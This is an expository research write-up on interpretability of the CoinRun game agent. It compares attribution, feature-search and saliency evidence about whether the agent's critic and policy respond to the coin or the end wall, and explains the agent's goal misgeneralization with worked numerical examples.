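| Points for coin and wall | Coin and wall together, as in training | Coin alone | Wall alone |
|---|---|---|---|
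| 1 and 1 | +2 | +1 | +1 |
| 3 and −1 | +2 | +3 | −1 |
| 0 and 2 | +2 | 0 | +2 |

All three critics make the same predictions in training, and so the same errors. In moved-coin levels, their estimates would differ as if they had different goals. The second critic's estimate would be higher when the coin is in mid-level than when it is at the end, and would drop when the bare wall comes into view. The coin would not affect the third critic's estimate.

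In a simple model of the critic, the division of weight between the coin and the wall depends on the random starting weights and not on the reward. Suppose the critic's estimate is b + p × coin + q × wall, where both signals are 1 at the end of the level and 0 everywhere else. The squared error depends on p and q only through their sum, so gradient descent changes both by the same amount and the difference between them stays fixed. For example, if p and q both start at 0 and end at 1, then starting them at −1 and 1 would make them end at 0 and 2. A real network also has to learn to detect the coin and the wall, and whichever is easier to detect will probably get more weight.

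The coin and the wall may also not always appear together in the actual game. The view is centred on the character, so from a high platform near the end, the wall could be in view while the coin is below the bottom edge. The character would be about to succeed, so an accurate critic would give a high estimate without the coin in view. Frames like this would favour some reliance on the wall.

Attribution is more useful than the training record here because it uses the network's own weights. Applied to the simple model, integrated gradients would return 1 and 1, 3 and −1, or 0 and 2, whichever was true. The positive contributions from the 2020 agent's coin feature therefore seem to rule out 0 and 2, but only if the feature responds to the coin itself. If it responds to a coin and the foot of the wall together, part of what the team counted as the coin's contribution belongs to the wall. Without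 a figure for the wall, a positive contribution from the coin fits either of the other two divisions.

### What a positive contribution does not imply

A positive contribution doesn't necessarily mean that a stronger coin signal would raise the value estimate, or that removing the signal would lower it. Suppose, in another made-up case, that the estimate is 0.90 without a coin signal, 0.95 when the signal has strength 1, and 0.93 at strength 2. If nothing else changes, the sum rule makes the coin's contribution at strength 2 equal to +0.03. But at strength 2, a slightly stronger signal would lower the estimate and a slightly weaker one would raise it. Integrated gradients averages the slope over the whole line from zero, so the contribution can be positive where the local slope is negative.

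Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a general version of this. Their theorem covers every method that is *complete*, meaning that it obeys the sum rule, and *linear*, meaning roughly that features which act independently get independent contributions. Integrated gradients is both. Now imagine someone who sees only the contribution of a feature and has to decide between two accounts of what happens when that feature changes a little, for example that the output rises or that it falls. If the possible networks include simple piecewise linear functions, then

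specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Specificity is the chance of accepting the first account when it is true, and sensitivity is the chance of rejecting it when the second is true, each measured on the network where that chance is lowest. Someone who decides by tossing a coin gets 0.5 for both, and so does as well as the theorem allows. For any behaviour near the current input and any contribution, the proof constructs a network that has both. It bends the network's function somewhere between the starting point and the input, which changes the contribution but not the local behaviour.

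The theorem describes the worst case, and the 2020 agent's network may be far from it. The contributions are a good guide when a function is close to linear. But Bilodeau and colleagues also found problems in less contrived cases. For the functions axⁿ − x, with a drawn at random, the sign of the contribution disagreed with the sign of the slope at least a quarter of the time under their conditions. In tests on trained networks, integrated gradients did little better than guessing at predicting whether raising a feature would raise the output. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend the more direct test of changing the feature and running the network again.

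### Blinding the agent to saws and enemies

The 2020 team did change some of the features, by editing the network's weights. If v is the direction of a feature, a list of 32 channel strengths, the edit uses the matrix

P = I − vvᵀ/‖v‖².

P maps v to v − v = 0 and leaves any vector perpendicular to v unchanged. The team applied P to the weights of the next convolutional layer, so that layer's output no longer depended on the part of its input along v. Since each direction was close to a single channel, this amounted to disconnecting that channel from the rest of the network.

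Two edited networks, one blind to the buzzsaw feature and the other to the feature for enemies moving left, each played 10,000 levels. The original network also played 10,000 levels with invisible buzzsaws, to test the effect of complete blindness to them. The table gives the percentage of levels each agent failed, by cause.

| Network and game | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several causes or other |
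|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Blind to buzzsaws | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Blind to enemies moving left | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |
| Original, invisible buzzsaws | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

Disconnecting the buzzsaw feature raised deaths from buzzsaws from 37 levels to 1,276, while deaths from other causes stayed about the same. Disconnecting the feature for left-moving enemies raised deaths from those enemies from 16 levels to 469. Deaths from right-moving enemies also rose, from 12 to 97, perhaps because enemies can turn around. The agents could still run and jump, and each had mainly lost the ability to avoid one kind of danger. This is strong evidence that the two features influence the agent's behavior.

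The edit only partly blinded the agent to buzzsaws. Making buzzsaws invisible raised the original agent's rate of death by buzzsaw to 32.20% of levels, and the edit produced only about 39% of that increase. Repeating the procedure raised this to around 50% at most before other abilities suffered. The network must therefore have other ways of detecting buzzsaws, which a list of labelled features would miss. The same could be true of coins and walls.

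One of the agent's ordinary failures fits the result for buzzsaws. A moving enemy briefly hid a buzzsaw while the character was in mid-air, and the character drifted too far to the right. By the time the saw came back into view, the character could no longer avoid it.

*Saliency as causality*, an unfinished and undated draft, provides weaker evidence from a different CoinRun agent, one with a memory. It reports that when the agent's internal signal for a buzzsaw was replaced with its signal for a box, on which the character can safely land, the agent jumped onto buzzsaws much more often. The draft gives no figures for this, so it supports the 2020 result only in a general way.

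In 2020, the team chose which features to edit based on their contributions to the value estimate, but the extra deaths after the edits occurred because the policy also used those features. The edits therefore do not show whether attribution measured the contributions to the value estimate correctly. Checking this would require comparing the value estimates of the original and edited networks on the same images.

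Attributions seem to predict the effects of an edit better in some layers than in others. Lundstrom and colleagues ranked the units of a photograph classifier by conductance and switched them off, highest first. In a convolutional layer, this reduced the classifier's accuracy much faster than switching off units at random, but in a layer near the output, the order made little difference.

The 2020 team's article reports no such edit for the coin. The evidence that the coin feature matters is its contributions to the value estimate and one background shape that the network mistook for a coin. The team did not test whether the feature affects the agent's actions, as the two hazard features do.

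To test it, the team would have had to look at what the agent did near the end of the level, because missing a coin doesn't kill the character and so wouldn't show up in a count of deaths. An agent that just runs right would touch the coin as often as before, whereas one that steers by the coin might stop short or wander. The edit would also have had to exclude the top left corner of the image, where the same channel detects the character's speed.

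## What became of the coin feature when the coin was moved

During training, the 2020 agent saw coins only at the end of a level. In June 2021, Jack Koch, Lauro Langosco, Jacob Pfau, James Le and Lee Sharkey applied the 2020 tools to the moved-coin levels they had built, to see how well the agent's coin feature worked on coins elsewhere. A forum post, *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (2021), reports the results. "Objective robustness failure" was the team's earlier name for goal misgeneralization.

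The team wanted to explain why this agent ran past coins that were not at the end of the level, even though *Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) had found that coins contributed positively to the 2020 agent's value estimate. The critic might have valued a moved coin highly while the policy ignored it, since the value estimate does not choose the actions. Alternatively, both might have ignored a coin in an unfamiliar place.

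### Less attribution and no clean coin feature

Koch and colleagues first looked at attribution. They report that the coin generally no longer received any positive attribution on moved-coin levels, whereas in an example from the 2020 team's public interface, it contributes positively to the value estimate. This suggests that the critic ignores moved coins too, though "generally" allows for exceptions. The post shows one frame from each setting and doesn't give a count of frames or an average contribution.

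The team then repeated the feature search on frames from moved-coin levels, computing new directions and looking at the patches that activated each one most. The 2020 analysis had produced one direction that clearly picked out coins. This time, several directions had many coins among their patches, some together with buzzsaws and others with coloured ground. None seemed to detect coins regardless of their surroundings.

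Koch and colleagues called these results "somewhat inconclusive". They thought the network was sensitive to the coin in some way they could not pin down, and that how it detected coins appeared to depend on context. Their clearer evidence was a plot of the value estimate over one episode, in which the estimate reacted far more strongly to the end wall than to the coin.

Moving the coin does not change the network's weights, so the filter that responded to coins in training was still there. Its response to a coin may have changed, because a coin in the middle of a level has different surroundings. The NMF directions may have changed even if every filter responded to coins exactly as before, because NMF computes them afresh from each set of frames.

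Finding a single coin feature in training is also weak evidence that the network detected coins independently of context, because coins appeared in only one context during training. If the network had a separate detector for coins on coloured ground, training would rarely have revealed it.

Jacob Hilton, who led the work on the 2020 agent and helped the 2021 team with the tools, replied in a comment under the post. Hilton had no doubt that the agent was best described as trying to reach the end of the level. All four of Hilton's objections were to what the team had inferred about the network's internals.

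### The game had changed as well

The 2020 agent was trained on the original CoinRun, but the moved-coin levels were built on the Procgen version, which lacks the two velocity squares. The images from those levels therefore differed from the agent's training images in more than the coin's position. A table of the four possible combinations shows the gap in the comparison.

| Game shown to the 2020 agent | Coin at the end wall | Coin moved |
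|---|---|---|
| Original, with velocity squares | Analysed in 2020 | Not reported by either team |
| Procgen version, without squares | Not reported by either team | Analysed in 2021 |

The two analyses differ in both the coin and the game, so any difference between their results could be due to the coin, the game or both. Analyzing either of the other two combinations would help separate the two effects.

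The missing squares could matter for the coin feature in particular, because the same channel also responds to one of them. Without that square, the channel responds to whatever background is in the corner instead. Its total contribution to the value estimate could then shrink even if its response to coins didn't change.

The agent ran competently to the right-hand end of the modified levels, so it could still play without the squares. The change of version is therefore a poor explanation for why it ignored the coin. It could still explain the change in attribution, because a network can choose workable actions even when its value estimate is inaccurate.

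Hilton pointed out that the supplementary material to *Understanding RL Vision* includes weights and interfaces for both versions of the game. A researcher could therefore take the network trained on Procgen CoinRun and show it Procgen levels with the coin at the end and others with the coin moved. Neither set of levels would have the velocity squares, which were also absent during the network's training.

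### How a coin direction can drop off the list

Hilton next objected that the 2021 team had used the moved-coin frames both to choose the most important directions and to measure attribution. The team might have missed a coin direction that still contributed something, but now too little to be selected.

The selection works on the size of the contributions. Suppose, as was nearly true in the 2020 agent, that every direction is a single channel. If C<sub>ij</sub> is the contribution of channel j in row i of the table, and the factorization keeps only the channels in a set K, the squared error it leaves is

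Σ C<sub>ij</sub>², summed over all rows i and all channels j outside K.

The error is smallest when K contains the channels with the largest sums of squared contributions. In a made-up example, the factorization can keep four of five channels. Each channel makes a fixed number of equal-sized contributions, measured in percentage points of the value estimate. When the coin moves, only the size of the coin's contributions changes, falling from 2.0 points to 0.8.

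| Channel | Number of contributions | Size in training | Sum of squares | Size with the coin moved | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buzzsaw | 800 | 1.5 | 1,800 | 1.5 | 1,800 |
| Coin | 300 | 2.0 | 1,200 | 0.8 | 192 |
| Enemy moving left | 500 | 1.5 | 1,125 | 1.5 | 1,125 |
| Enemy moving right | 400 | 1.5 | 900 | 1.5 | 900 |
| Long left-facing wall | 300 | 1.4 | 588 | 1.4 | 588 |

In training, the coin ranks second on the list of features and the wall does not appear. When the coin is moved, the wall ranks fourth and the coin drops off the list, although a coin still raises the critic's value estimate by 0.8 points. The ranking exaggerates the coin's drop because it squares each contribution, so a contribution 40% as large counts for only 16% as much. The wall now appears on the list even though walls affect the value estimate exactly as they did in training.

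In the 2020 team's display, the coin's remaining 0.8 points would go into the residual, so a viewer would not see the colour assigned to coins.

The coin could drop out even without weakening, because the mix of frames probably changed too. In training, an episode ends as soon as the character reaches the coin. On a moved-coin level, an agent that misses the coin and reaches the end after 100 steps can stay beside the end wall for the other 900. If the saved frames come from whole episodes, many of them will show the wall and no coin. Suppose the coin in the example still contributes 2.0 points each time, but only 60 times instead of 300. Its sum of squares is 60 × 4 = 240, again less than the wall's. The 2021 post does not say how the team sampled its frames, so it is hard to judge how much this mattered.

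### Firing less and being used less

With integrated gradients, a contribution is an activation a times an average slope s̄. The activation depends on the layers up to 2b, and the slope depends on how the later layers use it. If a coin's contribution really did shrink, a drop in either factor could explain it. Hilton suggested that the coin direction might activate less on moved-coin levels or might matter less to the value estimate, and that it was probably a mixture of both.

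In the made-up example, the coin's contribution fell from 2.0 points to 0.8. Any of the changes in this table would produce that result.

| Case | Activation a | Average slope s̄ | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 2.00 | 1.00 | 2.0 |
| Fires less | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.8 |
| Used less | 2.00 | 0.40 | 0.8 |
| Both | 1.25 | 0.64 | 0.8 |

The second row describes a problem of perception. The "coin detector" would be responding partly to the wall beside the coin, so it would respond weakly to a coin on its own. The rest of the network might value coins as much as before but receive a weaker signal. In the third row, the network detects the moved coin well, but its later layers assign the coin less value. This would be stronger evidence about what the critic had learned to value, because a failure to detect the coin could not explain it.

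Attribution can vanish completely in the second way. Suppose the value estimate depends on a coin signal c and an end-wall signal w like this:

F(c, w) = 0.90 + 0.02cw.

At the end of a training level, the coin signal c and the wall signal w are both 1, the estimate is 0.92, and integrated gradients attributes 0.01 to each signal. When the coin is in the middle of the level instead, c is still 1 but w is 0. The slope with respect to c is 0.02w, which is zero along the whole integration path, so the coin receives no attribution even though the coin feature is as active as before. In this example, a coin raises the critic's estimate only when the end wall is also in view.

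The two factors are partly linked, because the average slope is taken along a line that ends at the current activations. For example, if the value estimate levels off as the coin signal grows, a weaker signal stays on the steeper part of the curve and has a higher average slope. The attribution then falls proportionally less than the activation. Changes in other features can also alter the slope, as the wall does above.

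A researcher could avoid part of this difficulty by directly measuring how strongly the coin channel activates at each coin's position, both in training levels, where the coin is at the end, and in levels where it has been moved. This requires no attribution or factorization. The 2021 post does not report such a measurement, so its result is compatible with both a network that detects moved coins clearly and one that hardly detects them.

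### Coins among the strongest examples

Hilton's last objection was that the strongest patches may overstate how much a direction responds to coins, just as they had overstated the response of the "buzzsaw or platform" feature to buzzsaws.

This could explain why coins turned up together with buzzsaws. A direction might have an activation of 1.0 for a buzzsaw and 1.1 for a buzzsaw with a coin next to it. If the two are seldom side by side in training levels, the patches that activate the direction most will show only buzzsaws, and a person will label it "buzzsaw". When the coin can be anywhere, some coins land near buzzsaws, and those patches activate the direction most. It now seems to detect coins and buzzsaws, although it responds to every image just as it did before. In the same way, a direction for platforms could seem to detect coins on coloured ground.

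The post's description also fits a direction with some patches that show a coin without a buzzsaw and others that show a buzzsaw without a coin. Such a direction would respond to either object, perhaps because NMF had combined two channels that it kept separate on the training frames. NMF's summary would then have changed without any change in how the network detects coins.

Checking how each direction responds to isolated coins would help distinguish these cases. Counting the directions that show coins, as the 2021 analysis in effect did, is not enough.

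### Whether new levels can refute an old feature

Another commenter, adamShimi, questioned the purpose of repeating the analysis. The two analyses used different environments, so features found on moved-coin levels did not seem able to invalidate those in the 2020 article.

The 2020 results remain correct as a description of the training levels, whatever happens in other levels, because the patches shown did contain coins. But calling the direction a "coin detector" also implies that coins are what make it respond, so people naturally expect it to respond to a coin in the middle of a level. Levels with the coin moved are a fair test of that wider claim. The test requires measuring the original direction in those levels, whereas the 2021 team looked for new directions there.

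In 2020, Hilton and colleagues listed the trustworthiness of real-image examples as an open question. They warned that such examples may not distinguish what causes a feature to respond from what merely appears alongside it.

adamShimi also suggested that the repeated analysis might help to explain another of the team's results. Agents trained with the coin moved more often died or got stuck more frequently. But those agents had different training and therefore different weights, so features from an agent that had always trained with the coin at the end can offer only a hint about them.

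Rohin Shah, later the first author of *Goal Misgeneralization*, posted a draft newsletter summary in the comments that was more confident about the team's features than the team had been. It said the 2020 tools showed that both the policy and the value function attended much more to the right wall than to the coin. The attribution in the post covers only the value estimate. The 2020 method can be applied to any output of the network, including the actor's, but the post does not report applying it to the actor's output on moved-coin levels. Its findings about the policy come from watching the agent play.

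### Keeping the directions fixed

Hilton proposed changing the analysis to choose the directions on unmodified levels and then measure their attribution on levels where the coin had been moved. The coin direction would then remain in the analysis however small its contribution became.

In practice, a researcher would first let the agent play training levels and apply NMF to the attributions, as in 2020. The table of directions, H, stays fixed from then on. The researcher would next compute attributions on moved-coin levels. For the positive or negative part r of the attributions at each position, the program looks for the non-negative amounts w that minimise

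‖r − wH‖².

This is the second half of the usual factorization, without the step that adjusts the directions. The coin direction was close to a single channel in the 2020 agent, so reading off that channel's contributions would give nearly the same result.

In the made-up example, this procedure would show 0.8 points for the coin, where the re-selected list showed nothing. Recording the channel's activation at the same positions would show whether the value dropped from 2.0 because the channel fired more weakly or because the critic used it less. Strong activation with almost no contribution would mean that the information was available to the critic but received little weight. Weak activation would suggest that the detector depends on the coin's surroundings.

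The result would be easier to interpret if the rest of the set-up stayed as close to training as possible. Both sets of levels would use the same version of the game, and the comparison would include only positions where there is a coin, to exclude the channel's response to the velocity square. It would also report the residual, because directions from training frames may fit moved-coin frames badly. If most of the attribution around a coin lies outside those directions, a small attribution to the coin direction does not mean that the coin has little effect.

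The experiment is also limited because integrated gradients can give the coin a contribution of zero in cases like F(c, w), even though the network detects it. Fixed directions would remove the selection problem but leave open how the coin and the wall combine. To study that, a researcher could show the network the same view with and without a coin, both near the end wall and far from it, and compare the four value estimates.

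### No published result

No one is known to have published an account of running Hilton's experiment. The materials have been available for years. The 2020 team released its code and weights, and the 2021 team released its modified game. When Langosco and colleagues published the work as a conference paper in 2022, they left out the repeated search for features and tested the critic in other ways.

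Neel Nanda later included the broader problem in *200 COP in MI Interpreting Reinforcement Learning*, a list of concrete open problems (COP) in mechanistic interpretability (MI), the field that tries to work out how networks compute their outputs. In Problem 8.7, he asks whether researchers can build on the 2020 techniques to predict CoinRun's goal misgeneralization. This is harder than what Hilton proposed, because researchers would have to make the prediction from the network and its training levels, before anyone had seen what the agent does with a moved coin. The experiment with fixed directions uses frames from the moved-coin levels.

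A public table for tracking work on Nanda's list, *RL interpretability*, has no entry for problem 8.7, although another problem has a note from April 2023. This is only weak evidence that nobody tried the problem, since researchers were not required to fill in the table.

Later studies of similar agents addressed other questions. Trim and Grayston's *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) identified features for walls and paths in a network trained on mazes, and found that the agent tended to head for the top right corner. That agent misgeneralizes much as the CoinRun agents do, but in a game without a coin or an end wall. *Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compared five CoinRun agents that used different methods of exploring and learning.

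## What the critic responds to: the end wall or the coin

The 2021 team's clearest evidence about the critic was a plot of its value estimate over one episode in which the coin had been moved. The estimate rose most as the character was about to reach the end wall. The team thought it plausible, but not certain, that the estimate had responded to the coin at all.

The coin was not in its usual place, so the curve from this single episode shows that a critic can raise its value estimate at the end wall without a coin beside it. A critic that needed to detect both the coin and the wall would not have done so.

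The episode is weak evidence of how much the coin matters, because the whole image changes as the character runs. A buzzsaw that comes into view together with the coin could cancel the coin's effect on the curve. By the time the wall appears, the character has passed most of the dangers, and the critic could be responding to that. A commenter asked whether the team had tried several episodes. The team's post also doesn't make clear whether the network was the 2020 agent or one of their own.

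### Eight groups of images

Langosco and colleagues later compared a critic's average output across eight groups of CoinRun images, 950 images in total. The groups covered the beginning, middle, end and "after end" of levels, each with and without a visible coin. "After end" presumably means beyond the end wall, which the team made passable for another experiment.

The average was much higher at the end of the level than at the beginning or in the middle. The coin made no significant difference at any stage.

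In training, a higher estimate at the end of the level is correct because the coin is close and most of the dangers are past. For images of the end without a coin, the correct estimate is close to zero, because an agent that gets there without touching the coin will receive no reward unless it turns back. The critic's average estimate for these images was still about as high as when the coin was present.

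The images from earlier in the level are harder to interpret because a critic predicts the reward its own policy will collect. This policy often runs past coins, so even a perfectly accurate critic would predict less reward from a coin in the middle of the level than from one at the end. Its estimate should still rise when a coin is directly in the character's path.

In *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Koch, Langosco and colleagues expect a network to be especially likely to learn a proxy when the true reward is hard to predict without it. The end wall may be such a proxy for the critic, because it fills far more of the image than the coin does.

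### How small an effect the test could miss

The error bars in the 2022 test are *bootstrapped* 95% confidence intervals. To calculate one, a program randomly draws as many value estimates from a group as the group contains, with repeats allowed, and averages them. It does this many times and reports the range that covers the middle 95% of the averages.

A coin effect that is not significant could still exist. If two groups each contain n independent images, and the value estimates within each group have a standard deviation of s, the margin of error on the difference between their averages is about

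1.96 s √(2/n).

The paper doesn't report s or specify whether 950 is the total or the number in each group. The table gives the margin for three made-up values of s, all in percentage points of the coin's reward.

| Standard deviation within a group | Margin with 950 images in total, about 119 per group | Margin with 950 images per group |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.3 | 0.4 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 0.9 |
| 20 | 5.1 | 1.8 |

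With a standard deviation of 10, a coin effect of 2 points would probably not show up in the smaller sample but almost certainly would in the larger one. Images from the same episode resemble each other, so the real margins of error could be wider.

Comparing each image that has a coin with an exact copy without one would allow a much finer test, because differences between levels would not affect the result. With 119 pairs and a standard deviation of 1 point in the differences, the margin of error would be about 0.2 points. The paper does not report how the team obtained the images without coins, and separate error bars for each group would not show the precision gained from pairing.

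The 2022 agents also trained with normalized rewards, meaning the training program rescaled the rewards as it ran. The critic's raw output is therefore not a chance of success, whereas for the 2020 agent it roughly is. A reader can compare the eight averages with each other but cannot convert the gaps between them directly into percentage points.

### Maps of pixel slopes

To see which parts of the image raised the estimate at the end of a level, Langosco and colleagues made *saliency maps*, which highlight the parts of an input that an output is most sensitive to. For each pixel p, they took the slope of the value estimate V with respect to the pixel's red, green and blue values and averaged the three:

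M(p) = ⅓ Σ ∂V/∂x(p, k), summed over the three colours k.

They then divided each map by its largest absolute value and blurred the result. Blue marks pixels with a positive slope, and red marks pixels with a negative slope.

These maps show the effect of individual pixels, whereas the 2020 team's integrated gradients show the effect of features in a hidden layer. The maps use only the gradient at the image itself, so their values do not add up to a known total. Dividing each map by its own maximum also removes the scale, so a strong colour in one frame can represent a smaller effect than a pale colour in another.

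A pixel slope measures how much the critic's output would change if one pixel became slightly brighter. Removing a coin is a much larger change to the image. Where the critic's response to the coin has levelled off, the slope can be close to zero even if removing the coin would change the output.

The signs of the slopes were hard to interpret, so the team looked only at their size. Buzzsaws, for example, sometimes appeared to have a positive influence. This need not mean that the critic's estimate is higher when saws are present, because brightening a pixel could raise the estimate by making the saw look less like a saw.

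The processing may also have made the coin look less important than it was. Suppose a coin detector responds to yellow, so that more red or green raises the value estimate and more blue lowers it. Its slopes of +1, +1 and −1 would average to one third, while a wall detector that responds equally strongly to all three colours would average 1. The blur also mixes each pixel with its neighbours in a five-by-five square, so nearby positive and negative slopes partly cancel. This could affect a small object like a coin more than a tall wall.

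The maps gave large values to the end wall, and occasionally to the coin, enemies and buzzsaws, both in training levels and in levels where the coin had been moved. Langosco and colleagues report that the maps highlighted the end wall at least as much as the coin. They conclude that the wall appears more important to the value estimate, but that the coin might still be somewhat important.

### Why a map needs a test

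Their caution fits earlier work on saliency maps. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) collected 46 claims about game-playing agents from 11 papers that used such maps as evidence. In 40 of the claims, researchers used the map to support an explanation of what the agent had learned. Only 3 came with further experimental evidence.

Atrey and colleagues then tested some of their own explanations by changing the game. In Breakout, a player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. According to a well-known account, trained agents aim for a tunnel through the bricks, and one of the maps highlighted such a tunnel. But when they moved the bricks sideways or mirrored the whole scene, the highlight did not follow the tunnel as this account predicts it would. It seemed to depend heavily on the tunnel's position on the screen.

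Their second case involved Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, where the maps strongly highlighted the displayed score. The team changed the score display in four ways, including holding it constant and replacing it with random values. All four changes reduced the agent's reward, by different amounts, but the maps stayed much the same. So a researcher could not have used the maps to predict which change would reduce the reward most.

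Even the pattern a researcher sees in the maps may not be there. Enemies in Amidar seemed to stand out more when they were close to the player, but measurements over 1,000 frames did not support this. Moving the enemies closer or farther away had almost no effect on how strongly the maps highlighted them.

These experiments covered one training method and two games, so they don't show that the CoinRun maps are wrong, but they do show why a map needs a *counterfactual* test, which compares what happened with what would have happened if one thing had been different. Atrey and colleagues recommend changing the state of the game and letting the game draw the new image. Changing pixels directly can produce images the game would never draw, and a network's response to those may have little to do with how it plays.

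One way to test whether the critic responds to the coin is to compare its output on the same scene with and without one. The 950-image test compares averages in this way, and it measures the value estimate directly, without requiring anyone to interpret a map. How well it isolates the coin's effect depends on how the team made the images. Removing the coin from the game and redrawing the scene would change only the coin, but if the team sorted existing frames by whether a coin was visible, the two groups could also differ in other ways, such as how high the character was standing.

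Atrey and colleagues call an intervention "fat-hand" if it accidentally changes other relevant things as well. Moving the character from the middle of a level to the end is fat-hand because it changes the wall, the remaining obstacles and the surroundings all at once. The higher average at the end therefore doesn't prove that the wall is responsible, and none of the eight groups includes the end of a level with its wall removed. The episode with the passable wall is better evidence, because the value estimate peaked just to the left of the wall.

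### Can both findings about the critic be right?

The 2020 team found that the coin feature contributed positively to the value estimate, whereas the 2022 test showed no significant effect of the coin. The coin's position can't fully explain the difference. The 2020 result came from training levels, but the 2022 test showed no significant effect even in images of the end of a level with a coin in view, which should look much like training images.

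The two results come from different networks, trained for different lengths of time on different versions of the game. One critic may have learned to use the coin while the other did not, and different random starting weights alone could have caused this. Published data cannot rule this out, because no one has reported the 950-image test for the 2020 agent. The 2021 team did find that moved coins generally received no positive attribution in that agent, which suggests that the two critics respond the same way to a coin in mid-level. But that analysis also changed the version of the game, and it did not cover coins at the end of the level.

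The coin's effect could also be too small for the 2022 test to detect. The only measured effect of anything coin-like on the 2020 agent's value estimate is a single-step jump from 95% to 98% when the network mistook a background shape for a coin. If a coin raised the estimate by 3 points in only a third of the images, the average would rise by 1 point, which is less than most of the margins in the table above. For the network it used, the test does rule out an average coin effect anywhere near as large as the difference between the middle and the end of a level.

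A third possibility is that the critic's estimate was already close to its maximum at the end of the level, so the coin could raise it only slightly. This could explain the result for images of the end, but not for images of the beginning and middle, where the published average was much lower and a coin had room to raise it.

The most interesting possibility is that attribution gave the coin credit for a rise that the wall would have produced anyway. Let c and w be the strengths of the coin and wall signals, and suppose that either signal is enough to raise the estimate by 2 points:

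F(c, w) = 0.90 + 0.02(c + w − cw).

With both signals at 1, the estimate is 0.92. Integrated gradients attributes to the coin

∫₀¹ 0.02(1 − α) dα = 0.01,

which is half of the rise. But if the coin disappears, the estimate stays at 0.92, because the wall is enough. The coin has a positive contribution even though removing it changes nothing.

The table compares this critic with other made-up ones. All of them raise the estimate by 2 points when the coin and the wall appear together, as in training.

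| How the critic uses the signals | Coin's contribution at the end | Change if the coin disappears from the end | Change if a coin appears in mid-level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin and wall add 1 point each | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| Coin adds 3 points, wall subtracts 1 | +3 | −3 | +3 |
| Needs both signals | +1 | −2 | 0 |
| Either signal is enough | +1 | 0 | +2 |
| Either is enough, but the coin signal fires only beside a wall | +1 | 0 | 0 |
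| Uses only the wall | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the results of the 2022 test were exactly zero, they would fit only the last two critics. The positive contribution found in 2020 fits every critic except the one that uses only the wall. A critic with a coin signal that fires only beside a wall would produce both findings, so there would be no need to assume that the networks differed or that averaging hid an effect. The 2021 team's impression that the 2020 agent's coin detection depended on context and the misidentified background shape, which was next to a wall, also fit this critic.

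This doesn't show that the account is right for either network. The 2022 test could have missed effects of 1 to 3 points, so the other critics in the table remain possible. Running the 2020 agent on matched pairs of training images, with and without the coin, would settle much of this. If removing the coin barely changed the agent's value estimate, the positive attribution would mostly be credit for something the wall already supplied. If the estimate fell by several points, the 2020 agent's critic did use the coin, and the 2022 result would either apply only to a different network or reflect a test that was too coarse.

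## What the policy follows: a direction, a place or an object

The end wall raises the critic's value estimate, but the critic does not choose the actions, so the policy could be following something else. An agent that runs past a moved coin to the right-hand end might favour rightward actions whatever is in view, or it might be heading for a place or an object there. In CoinRun, a place and an object are much the same target. The image is centred on the character and the networks have no memory, so they can detect the end of a level only by what is visible there, mainly the end wall.

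The policy might also have a slight tendency to move toward coins that its tendency to run right usually hides. Coin-collection rates could reveal this, but only if compared with how often an agent indifferent to coins would touch them by accident.

### Coins taken by accident

Langosco and colleagues estimated that number by measuring how often the character would have passed through the coin's position if the agent could not see the coin. This baseline allows for the agent's skill and usual route, so any remaining difference, apart from chance, should come from seeing the coin.

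Agents trained with the coin always at the end of the level missed moved coins and went on to the end less often than the baseline predicts. The same paper's claim that the agent "generally ignores the coin completely" is therefore a little too strong.

The difference does not prove that the agents were pursuing coins. A visible coin could make the character jump because the network responds to it as it would to a box, and some of those jumps would hit the coin. An attempt can also end with the character dead or stuck, so if fewer attempts reach the end without the coin, the reason could partly be that more of them fail in these ways.

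Shah and colleagues trained their own agents with a different algorithm and found that the average reward over 1,000 episodes was nearly identical with visible and invisible coins. They concluded that their agent hit coins at random on its way to the end.

That comparison could have missed a small effect. If an agent takes a share p of the coins in n episodes of each kind, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about

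1.96 √(2p(1 − p)/n).

With p = 0.5 and n = 1,000 per condition, the 95% margin of error for the difference between conditions is 4.4 percentage points, although using the same levels for both could make it smaller. A visible coin may therefore have raised the collection rate by a few points in both teams' agents.

Stuart Armstrong and colleagues used a cruder baseline in *CoinRun*, a rule that randomly alternated between moving right, jumping right and moving right while pressing down. The rule took the coin in 55.50% of 50,000 moved-coin levels, while their standard agent, which had as much training as the 2022 agents, took it in 59.13%. By the formula above, a sample of that size has a margin of about 0.6 points, so the 3.63-point gap is not just chance.

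Armstrong and colleagues think it plausible that the trained agent did better only because it had learned to avoid monsters, lava and getting stuck. To check, they watched it play and saw it run past coins. But watching would probably not reveal a slight attraction to coins that changes the outcome in one level out of thirty.

The baseline also differs from the trained agent both in how often it reaches the coin alive and in how often it then touches the coin. The trained agent presumably gets further than the crude rule, but the rule's random jumping covers many heights and may hit more of the coins it passes. The made-up figures in this table show how an agent that ignores coins and one that is slightly drawn to them could produce the same total.

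| Agent | Gets as far as the coin | Touches the coin once there | Takes the coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crude rule | 74% | 75% | 55.5% |
| Trained agent, blind to coins | 98.5% | 60% | 59.1% |
| Trained agent, slightly drawn to coins | 90% | 65.7% | 59.1% |

Armstrong and one co-author also had a commercial interest in the comparison, because they worked at the company Aligned AI and the paper promotes a proprietary method called ACE as a remedy for goal misgeneralization. ACE compares unlabelled images from moved-coin levels with the training images and proposes two possible reward functions. A person picks one, and the agent trains on it for another 100,000 steps. This agent took 71.70% of the coins, and a version that pursued both candidates, with no person choosing between them, took 65.42%. The paper describes ACE's 16.20-point lead over the crude rule as more than four times the standard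 agent's lead, so a smaller lead for the standard agent makes ACE look better.

The ACE result is still a useful reference point. An agent with some training in seeking coins scored about 12.6 points higher at collecting them than the standard agent, so the standard agent was well short of what is possible on these levels.

### Random play and the most probable action

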